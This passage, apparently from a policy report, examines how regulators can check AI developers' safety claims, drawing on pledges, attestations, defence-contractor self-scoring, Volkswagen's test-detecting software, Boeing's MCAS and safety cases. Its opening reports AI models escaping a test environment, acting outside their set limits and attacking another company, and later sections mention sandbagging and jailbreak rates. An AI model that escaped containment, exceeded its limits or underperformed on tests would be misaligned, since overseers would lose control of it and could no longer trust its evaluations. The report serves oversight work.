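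Most of the letter's requests are better, because someone with access to the records could find out if the answers were false. The members wanted the logs of the incidents, a timeline, and the number of times in the past year that a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside the limits set for it. They also asked whether Anthropic had checked that Irregular's test environment was secure. Anthropic had concluded that the models believed the internet access was simulated, apparently from the reasoning that the models wrote out. The members cited Anthropic's own research finding that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested its conclusion in any other way.

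Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar's second letter, dated 2 September, called the reply insufficient (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). The reply did not include the logs or address the guarantee. Leaving the guarantee unaddressed was arguably more honest than giving it, but it would have been better to explain why no developer could give one.

Casar had a stronger objection to another statement in the reply, that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "would have prevented the behavior" in all three incidents. He called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" as long as the company kept the logs to itself. Anthropic could support the statement by replaying the incidents with the safeguards switched on while outsiders watch. It had already agreed to an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Casar asked it to publish METR's findings in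 full and to name a date.

Officials who want fewer incidents could ask for a few specific promises instead of the guarantee. For example, Anthropic could promise to confirm before each test that the test environment is cut off from the internet, to use a monitor that records any outgoing traffic, and to report an escape within three days. An inspector could check the first two promises at any time. The third still depends on Anthropic's honesty, but the traffic records would give the inspector a fair chance of catching an unreported escape.

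### The case for pledges

Despite this record, pledges have real advantages, and speed is the clearest. The White House obtained its first commitments less than eight months after ChatGPT's launch. Legislation took longer. California's governor vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, which took effect only in 2026. For more than two years, American officials had mostly voluntary promises to rely on.

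Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of voluntary measures, accept that they let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and think about more than minimising legal risk. Countries with very different legal systems can also sign the same text. A detailed statute written in 2023 would probably have covered chatbots at length but barely addressed agents that escape from a test and attack another company.

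Perhaps the best argument for voluntary pledges is that they can become the basis for law. According to the White House text, companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Safety frameworks began as a few companies' own initiative, became a shared promise in Seoul, and then became a legal duty in California. By then most large developers had already written one, so it was difficult for any of them to argue that doing so was impossible.

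Critics answer that a pledge can delay the law it is meant to prepare for. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment may make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing, and legislators may then feel less pressure to act. Well-meaning companies can also struggle, because a voluntary measure does little to change what their suppliers and competitors do.

Both sides have a point, and which one is right about a given pledge depends a good deal on its wording. Lawmakers could turn the promise to publish a safety framework into a legal requirement because it named a document whose existence can be checked. They would have to work out what "empowering trust and safety teams" means before they could do the same with it. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they did about each commitment and what they changed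 because of it. The Paris Call's signatories could do this by May 2027, though the Call doesn't require it.

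## Signed statements and self-certification

A promise to "empower" safety teams is hard to enforce because no one person made it and nobody can say what would break it. A signed attestation about present facts, for instance that every employee logs in with two-factor authentication, can fix both problems. Self-certification goes further by allowing a maker to sell its product once it declares that the product meets the legal standard.

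### What a signature adds

A signature ties a named person to a specific statement. American defence contractors, for example, must have an "affirming official" who confirms every year that the company still meets its security requirements (Federal Register, 2025). Engineers who know of a problem then know whom to tell, and the official has a reason to ask them before signing.

Signing also creates legal liability for false statements. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) notes that "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor who signs without checking can be liable.

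That matters because many false statements are honest mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, 100 of them unsafe, suppose that the developers of 20 unsafe systems know about the problem and the developers of the other 80 don't. A penalty that deterred every liar would leave 980 signed statements, 80 of them about unsafe systems. The chance that a system with a signed statement is unsafe would fall only from 10% to 8.2%. If a penalty for carelessness also led the developers of half of those 80 systems to check properly, find the flaw and not sign, the chance would fall to 4.3%.

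In that second case, the improvement comes from the checking, because a signature alone gives officials no new observations of the system. At best, having to sign gives the signer a reason to check the system.

### Software suppliers to the US government

In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software and used it to enter several federal agencies. Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* traces the government's secure-software attestation form to this attack. Before the attack, SolarWinds had published a reassuring statement about its security practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sued, alleging that the statement was false, but dropped the case in November 2025 before trial.

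A 2022 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, required agencies to obtain a signed statement that a software producer followed certain secure development practices. CyberScoop reported that agencies couldn't buy from vendors that couldn't attest to those practices.

The form covered how a company makes software, such as whether it protects the computers it uses to build its products. A company could sign it honestly and still ship a product with a serious flaw.

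OMB withdrew the requirement in January 2026, and agencies may now choose whether to use the form. OMB's director called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) and told each agency to validate suppliers' security based on its own assessment of the risks. The memo has no data on what the form cost or whether it prevented attacks. "Unproven" is fair, but there was little time to test the requirement. The Commerce Department (2024), for example, issued its procedure for collecting the forms in June 2024, about 19 months before the withdrawal.

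### How defence contractors scored themselves

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a longer and more informative record of self-certification. Since 2016 it has required contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the department relied on bidders' own statements that they met the requirements, and government assessors verified this only "in some instances".

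Contractors later had to submit a score as well. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, and the lowest possible score is −203.

When the government did check, it often found that contractors fell short. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that they did not consistently implement the requirements. In a later audit, the same office attributed continuing gaps to contracting officers' failure to verify compliance. According to PubKGroup's summary of his remarks, John Ellis, an official at the agency that manages defence contracts, said that only 25% of the companies the agency had assessed over the previous few years were compliant. Those companies may not be typical, but each had a contract that required compliance.

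The best-documented case is MORSE, a contractor in Massachusetts. In January 2021 it gave itself a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was really −142, which is 246 points lower. MORSE left the old score on the official record for another eleven months, and corrected it three months after receiving a subpoena. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists these as facts that the company admitted.

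Some wrong scores involve no dishonesty. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit body that accredits outside assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements and conceded that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor". It explained that IT staff who report a shortfall to their bosses are in effect reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB benefits from outside assessment, so it has an interest in saying that self-assessment fails, but its explanation is plausible and probably applies to AI developers too.

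Many contractors openly report that they fall short of their contracts' requirements. In a 2026 survey reported in Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026), the average self-reported score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. Contractors' confidence in the accuracy of their scores fell over the same period. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, paid for the survey.

### The move to outside assessment, and the pause

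The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors were telling the truth, and revised it in 2024. Firms with only basic contract information would still assess themselves. Firms with sensitive defence information would need an assessment by an accredited outside assessor every three years, and government assessors would examine firms with the most critical information.

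Self-assessments under the programme began in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement a year later, but on 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended that phase. For now it relies on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

The officials who suspended the phase blamed the cost and a shortage of assessors. Troutman (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives the Pentagon's own estimates for an assessment, which ranged from $4,042 to $117,768. The gap is so wide that the two agencies probably counted different things. If the larger figure includes the security measures themselves, much of it is the cost of measures that contractors had already promised to take.

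The shortage of assessors was a real problem. By August, The Cyber AB counted about 1,100 certified assessors, and about 2,000 contractors had obtained certificates since early 2025. GAO had warned in March that the department had not documented how it would cope with a shortage.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. The responses are good evidence that contractors find certification expensive, but poor evidence about security, since the respondents were largely the firms that would have had to pay. In late October the department's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

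Outside assessors evidently find things that firms miss. MeriTalk reported that in the CyberSheath survey, 63% of the contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Nearly all had hired help to prepare and presumably thought they were ready, but more than a third didn't pass the first time.

### What false statements have cost

The Justice Department recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in the 2025 fiscal year, by Mayer Brown's count, and had reached fifteen such settlements since October 2021. The 2025 sum is less than 1% of the $6.8 billion that the department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports for all False Claims Act cases that year.

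The government can pursue a false statement about cybersecurity even if no breach has occurred. A Justice Department official said that these cases are "not about data breaches" but "premised on misrepresentations". One university paid $1.25 million although nobody alleged that an outsider had ever broken into its systems.

Insiders do most of the detection. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of what it recovers. The whistleblower in the MORSE case received $851,000. Hogan Lovells notes that the Justice Department still reaches cyber settlements mainly through such suits.

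Even so, the chance of paying has been tiny. If only 20,000 of the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 contractors hold sensitive information, and three quarters of those break the rules, as in Ellis's sample, then 15,000 firms are breaking them. Even if all fifteen settlements had been with these firms, only one in 1,000 would have paid. If each had paid $4.6 million, as MORSE did, the expected penalty would be about $4,600 per firm, which is close to the Pentagon's estimate of the cost of its cheapest assessment and far less than the cost of repairing a weak network.

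The estimate is rough because it leaves out cases still in progress and contracts that a company might lose. But it fits the judgment of MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, that contract terms with self-assessments "are not an effective deterrent".

### Cars that passed only in the laboratory

Carmakers' declared emissions could accurately report a car's test result and still mislead, because the test had become a poor guide to driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official figures for new European cars with their fuel use on the road. It found that the cars emitted more carbon dioxide than declared, by about 8% in 2001 and about 39% in 2017. Much of this gap came from legal practices, such as testing at the warmest temperature that the rules allowed.

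Volkswagen went further and cheated. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

The two Volkswagens had passed in the Californian regulator's own laboratory. Their software used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect an official test, and turned the emission controls fully on only then. Even an independent and competent tester following the standard procedure therefore got the wrong result. The researchers were able to measure the true emissions because they drove the cars through Los Angeles, which the software didn't detect as a test.

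Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after American regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

The affair has cost the company more than €30 billion. A penalty of that size could have deterred almost any company that expected to pay it, so the people responsible probably thought nobody would find out.

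Regulators then changed the tests. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a test on the road as well as in the laboratory, though at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Since 2020, national authorities have had to test a sample of cars already on the market. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. The US Environmental Protection Agency told makers in 2015 that it would add tests they couldn't predict.

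Europe also replaced its old laboratory test, and new cars now record their own fuel use, so officials can measure the gap between declared emissions and those from ordinary driving. The Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than declared. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times the declared amount, largely because drivers charge them much less than the official calculation assumes.

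### Boeing's staff as the regulator's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers decide on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. Boeing pays its employees for this work, but their findings count as the FAA's. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

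One of the delegated subjects was MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In Boeing's early description, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speed, but didn't update the safety assessment it sent to the FAA. The agency's flight testers knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they hadn't known about it.

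A House committee's 2020 investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the simulator test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

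Some of them may have been afraid to. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on two flights. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

The FAA was relying on its delegates to tell it what the outdated documents left out. Defenders of delegation could still argue that Boeing's silence was the real failure, because FAA engineers working from the same documents might have missed the problem too. Airlines and foreign regulators had a certificate from the FAA and little way of knowing how much of the checking Boeing's own staff had done.

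The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in November 2020 with software that compares readings from two sensors. The FAA inspected each new plane itself, and only in September 2025 did it let Boeing resume issuing some final certificates, in alternate weeks. Congress kept delegation, but a law of December 2020 requires the FAA to validate a maker's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical systems.

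### What Europe lets AI providers certify themselves

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on self-certification for the systems it classes as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or the courts | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
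| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | An outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | As a rule, the body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |

General-purpose models such as Fable 5 come under separate rules.

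A provider that assesses itself must confirm that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, check the system's technical documentation against those requirements, and verify that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and puts the CE mark on the system. Nobody outside the company has to run the system. A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document its reasons.

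Authorities can investigate later and demand the documents. A provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two is the limit.

As a result, a company can certify its own software for sorting job applicants or assessing asylum claims, but software in a medical scanner usually needs an outside check. The Act's preamble explains that existing certifiers have experience in product safety, while these AI systems pose different risks. It describes the limited use of outside bodies as suitable "at least in an initial phase".

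The vagueness of the requirements may be a bigger difficulty. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", and accuracy must be at an "appropriate" level. Technical standards are supposed to make these requirements measurable, but they were late, which was a main reason for the postponement. Without the standards, a provider that signs the declaration is largely certifying that it meets its own reading of the law. OpenAI had the same freedom when it interpreted its own safety framework in California.

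### When self-certification works

Defenders of self-certification usually argue, correctly, that makers know their products best and that regulators don't have the staff to check everything. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that taking back the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The Cyber AB, although it criticises self-assessment, also thinks the Pentagon couldn't build a large enough inspection force of its own.

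But a maker's knowledge of its product supports self-certification only if other people have some way to find out what the maker knows. Volkswagen's engineers knew about the software, and Boeing's staff knew about the simulator test, but that knowledge did not reach the regulator in either case.

American taxpayers sign every return under penalty of perjury, but they misreport far more of the income that nobody else reports. The Internal Revenue Service estimated that, for 2014 to 2016, they misreported about 1% of income such as wages, which employers report separately and withhold tax from. The figure was 6% for income that somebody else reported without withholding tax, and 55% for income that nobody else reported. The same signature and penalty applied to all three kinds of income, so neither can explain the difference.

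Where no second record exists, a regulator can create one by testing a sample. American carmakers certify that their cars meet federal crash-safety standards, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. The safety regulator buys cars from ordinary dealers, crashes some and can order a recall. This works reasonably well because the standards specify the crash speed and the forces a test dummy may experience, and because the maker doesn't choose which car is tested. But it relies on correcting mistakes after the sale, which is harder to accept when a single failure could kill hundreds of people or when nobody can recall the product.

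Some signed statements about an AI release meet these conditions better than others. "The model we released is the one that CAISI tested" is a good statement to have signed, because officials can check it by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of files. "We have given you the results of every hacking test we ran" is harder for outsiders to check, but several employees would know if it was false. A signature adds very little to "Our safeguards are adequate", because the signer can sincerely believe it and be wrong.

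The second kind of statement depends on employees willing to speak. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious dangers but doesn't give them a share of any penalty. The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share, but it would cover a false statement about a model only if the developer was claiming federal money.

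## Developers' own test results and safety cases

A developer that reports that its safeguards stopped 990 of 1,000 attacks gives officials more evidence than one that signs a statement that its safeguards are adequate, because somebody ran the attacks and counted the failures. But the developer also chose the attacks, the version of the model, the pass mark and what to publish. Any of these choices, even if made honestly, can make it easier for an unsafe model to pass.

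### Where the developer's choices come in

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Their findings indicate how much developers leave to their own discretion.

Developers start by choosing which risks to test for. Nine of the 12 companies track between two and four kinds, usually drawn from hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Most don't explain why they left out the others. Cohere says it excludes the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves without human direction because it considers the studies of that risk methodologically immature. That is an odd reason, because weak studies don't show that a risk is low. None of the 12 commits to a process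 for finding kinds of risk that no one has identified yet.

Developers also choose how hard to try to draw out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools or more attempts. Testers call this "elicitation". Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task one time in ten. A test that allows a single attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who can try 50 times is more than 99% likely to succeed. Five of the 12 frameworks don't address whether the company's testers work as hard or as skilfully as a real attacker would. The testers may well be more skilled than most attackers, but they have less reason to keep going once the result looks good.

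A test result also applies only to the model version and safeguards tested. Meta's framework, for instance, committed the company to stress-testing safeguards only for models it was not considering for external release. Anthropic's 99% block rate for Fable 5 came from testing its new classifier against the technique the classifier was built to stop.

Most companies' pass marks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful", and none sets a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Some also measure risk relative to their competitors. Anthropic said in its 2025 framework that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed an equally dangerous model without them.

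A developer can also remove a threshold after its model exceeds it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, no longer had them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but the company published no reason that would let outsiders rule it out.

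Finally, the developer decides what to publish. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results.

Developers' own results still have some value. Developers do publish unfavourable results, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for hacking risk. Officials can give these more weight than favourable ones, because developers have little reason to invent evidence against their own models.

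### What happens when only the best run is reported

Suppose a well-protected model lets through 0.5% of jailbreak attempts and a poorly protected one lets through 3%. A test consists of 100 attempts, and a model passes if at most one succeeds. The well-protected model passes about 91% of the time and the poorly protected one about 19%. If officials initially estimate a 10% chance that a model is poorly protected, a pass lowers that estimate to about 2.3%.

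Suppose the developer runs the test five times, with fresh prompts each time, and shows officials only the best result. A poorly protected model will pass at least once about 66% of the time, and a well-protected one almost always will. Seeing a pass then lowers the chance that the model is poorly protected from 10% to only about 6.8%.

The developer hid four-fifths of the data from officials, which made a nearly conclusive test weak. If officials had counted all 500 attempts together and allowed at most five successes, the same 1% limit, a poorly protected model would have passed only about one time in 400. A pass would then have lowered the chance that the model was poorly protected to roughly 0.03%.

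Even an honest developer can report test results that are too favorable. An engineer who sees a bad result may look for a bug in the testing software, fix it and run the test again, but probably won't look for one after a good result. Officials can guard against this by asking for a log of every run, including those the developer discarded as faulty and the reason for discarding them.

### How the companies' frameworks scored

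Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Firm commitments scored higher than tentative phrases like "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could improve a great deal by using existing provisions.

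The frameworks provide for very little outside verification. Only OpenAI and G42 describe how outsiders could verify that safeguards against misuse are good enough, and both leave this verification to the company's discretion. G42 commits to a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promises a similar review but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company ran its tests without assessing their quality. All 12 companies scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could report their findings independently and without suppression.

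Measures against loss of control also scored poorly, with a median of 6%. The hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 suggest that this weakness matters.

The scores are useful for comparing what companies have committed to, but they don't measure safety. A company could have excellent practices and a thin framework, or the reverse. The ranking also depends on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, as the study discloses. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer commits it to pausing unilaterally. It explained the change at length.

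### What the EU expects in a model report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI limits several of the choices developers make when they test and report. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

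The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Under its text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, but the developer must still provide an interim one. The report has to include:

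- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
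- any available reports by outside evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings.

The requirement to include all relevant results is meant to prevent selective reporting, although the developer still judges which results are relevant. The random samples let officials check whether the developer scored the test sensibly, but five is a very small sample. If 3% of a model's answers were harmful, five random answers would include a harmful one only about 14% of the time, while 100 would include one about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a decision depends on a rare failure.

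The Code also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that could undermine its justification, it must update the report before releasing the change.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies when the developer has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

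The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no other known reason to think it more dangerous. This is sensible for a model that really is weaker than one already in use, but the reference can be any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025, provided that the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model could therefore skip outside testing because it resembles an older one that outsiders didn't test.

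The public may learn much less than the AI Office. Developers only have to publish a summary of the report, with sensitive parts removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### How a safety case works

A model report can contain hundreds of results and still leave officials unsure what conclusion they support together. A safety case is meant to explain how the results support its conclusion. Its main parts are a claim, an argument and evidence, and a good safety case also states its assumptions.

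Suppose a company wants to sell a programming assistant to the public, and officials worry that criminals will use it against hospitals. A very short safety case might look like this:

1. **Claim.** For the next six months, the assistant won't enable someone without hacking skills to break into a well-maintained hospital network.
2. **Argument.** To break in, an attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it. The assistant can't write such code even with its safeguards removed, so an unskilled attacker who relies on it will fail.
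3. **Evidence.** Testers removed the safeguards and gave the assistant 40 exploit-writing tasks, with 50 attempts at each. It solved none. Using the same methods, they got a stronger model to solve 25, so the test can detect the ability.
4. **Assumptions.** The tasks are no harder than a real attack, the company will sell the same model that it tested, the model didn't deliberately do badly, and an unskilled attacker can't get the code elsewhere.

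Officials can now challenge each step of the argument. An official might object that criminals sell exploit code online, so a beginner could buy the missing piece and use the assistant for everything else. The argument would then fail even though every test result was correct. Officials would probably not have thought of that objection from a table of results.

Writing down the assumptions also shows how uncertain the conclusion is. If the four assumptions are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. The assistant might still be safe if one of them is false, but the safety case would no longer show it.

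This is an inability argument, because it depends on the model being unable to do something. Stelling and colleagues mention two other common kinds. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model has the ability but claims that safeguards will prevent harm. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. As models improve, developers lose the option of arguing from inability. A safety case for Fable 5, for example, would need a control argument, since only its safeguards keep users from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

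### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when leaking or overflowing fuel reached a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

The *Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation for the British government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who produced it treated the work as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. The ministry's team later rated that hazard "tolerable".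 An independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without properly checking it.

The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft was hardly evidence of safety, because the people who prepared it would have concluded that the aircraft was safe even if it was dangerous. The Nimrod's thirty years of flying did count as evidence, but they couldn't rule out a rare fire, especially since later modifications had added to the risk.

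Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the problem isn't limited to one careless team, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. An AI developer with a release date has the same temptation as BAE Systems, and it doesn't have 30 years of use to rely on.

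Supporters of safety cases for AI have taken this criticism seriously. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, proposes that regulators also review "risk cases", which are arguments that the system is dangerous. It also recommends that regulators keep monitoring a safety case after approval and withdraw the approval quickly if a flaw emerges. Researchers at UK AISI make more modest claims for the method. They have published outlines and templates, partly to find out which evidence nobody yet knows how to produce.

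The proposal for risk cases is the best answer to Nimrod, because an independent reviewer was not enough there. A reviewer can approve a safety case because it seems plausible, or without even reading it, but someone assigned to argue against it has to look for flaws.

Continued monitoring depends on developers keeping their safety cases up to date, and at least one has weakened its promise to do so. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework said a safety case "will be updated" through new attacks on the model and revised ideas about threats. The later version says it "may be updated if deemed necessary".

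### AI medical devices and their recalls

The best test of developers' evidence would be to follow products after release and see whether the better-tested ones are safer. There are too few frontier models to do this yet, but it is possible for AI medical devices in the United States, most of which help radiologists read scans.

The FDA cleared about 97% of these AI medical devices through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market but does not always require testing on patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next because many of the older devices were not rigorously tested. The EU Code's exception for "similarly safe" models creates the same risk.

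Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public summaries for all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. About a quarter of the summaries stated that nobody had done a clinical performance study, and another fifth didn't specify whether anyone had. Of the 505 reported studies, only 12 were randomised trials and 41 others followed patients forward in time, while more than half had summaries that didn't describe the study's design. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 devices by December 2025 and could link only three to trials that measured patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions.

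Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices to compare recalls:

| Clinical study, according to the public summary | Devices | Recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None done | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern among 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

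Devices with a clinical study had a recall rate two thirds lower than those without one, but this may not be due to the studies, because the two groups differ in other ways. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. If these combined devices made up 57% of the devices without a study and only 5% of those with one, the recall rates would be 7.8% and 2.6%, as in the table, even if clinical studies made no difference.

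The real mix was probably less lopsided, because some of the gap remained after Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall in the first year with a study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges overlap enough that the true difference could be zero.

Recalls are also an imperfect sign of danger. A maker that monitors its device closely may recall it over a fault that a careless maker would miss. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early, but the companies may also sell more devices or monitor them more closely. The study also left out software updates that weren't labelled as recalls, although such updates are a common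 way to fix faulty AI products.

These problems don't matter if an official only wants to predict which devices will be recalled, because that requires only an association between reported studies and recalls. In Windecker and colleagues' data, 57% of the devices that stayed on the market had a reported study, compared with 30% of those recalled. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so a reported study is modest evidence that a device will stay on the market.

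The official deciding whether to require studies needs to know whether they prevent recalls. These comparisons can't establish that, because makers that pay for a study may be more careful in general. If the FDA began to require one, less careful makers would do the cheapest study that qualified, and a reported study would then be weaker evidence of a careful maker than it is now.

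## Testing and auditing by outsiders

Bringing in an outsider can take some choices about testing away from the developer, but how many depends on the arrangement. If the developer picks and pays the outsider, limits what the outsider can see and has to approve the report, the result may not deserve much more weight than one from the developer's own staff.

It helps to break "independent" into five questions:

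- Who appoints the tester? A developer that chooses can look for a lenient one.
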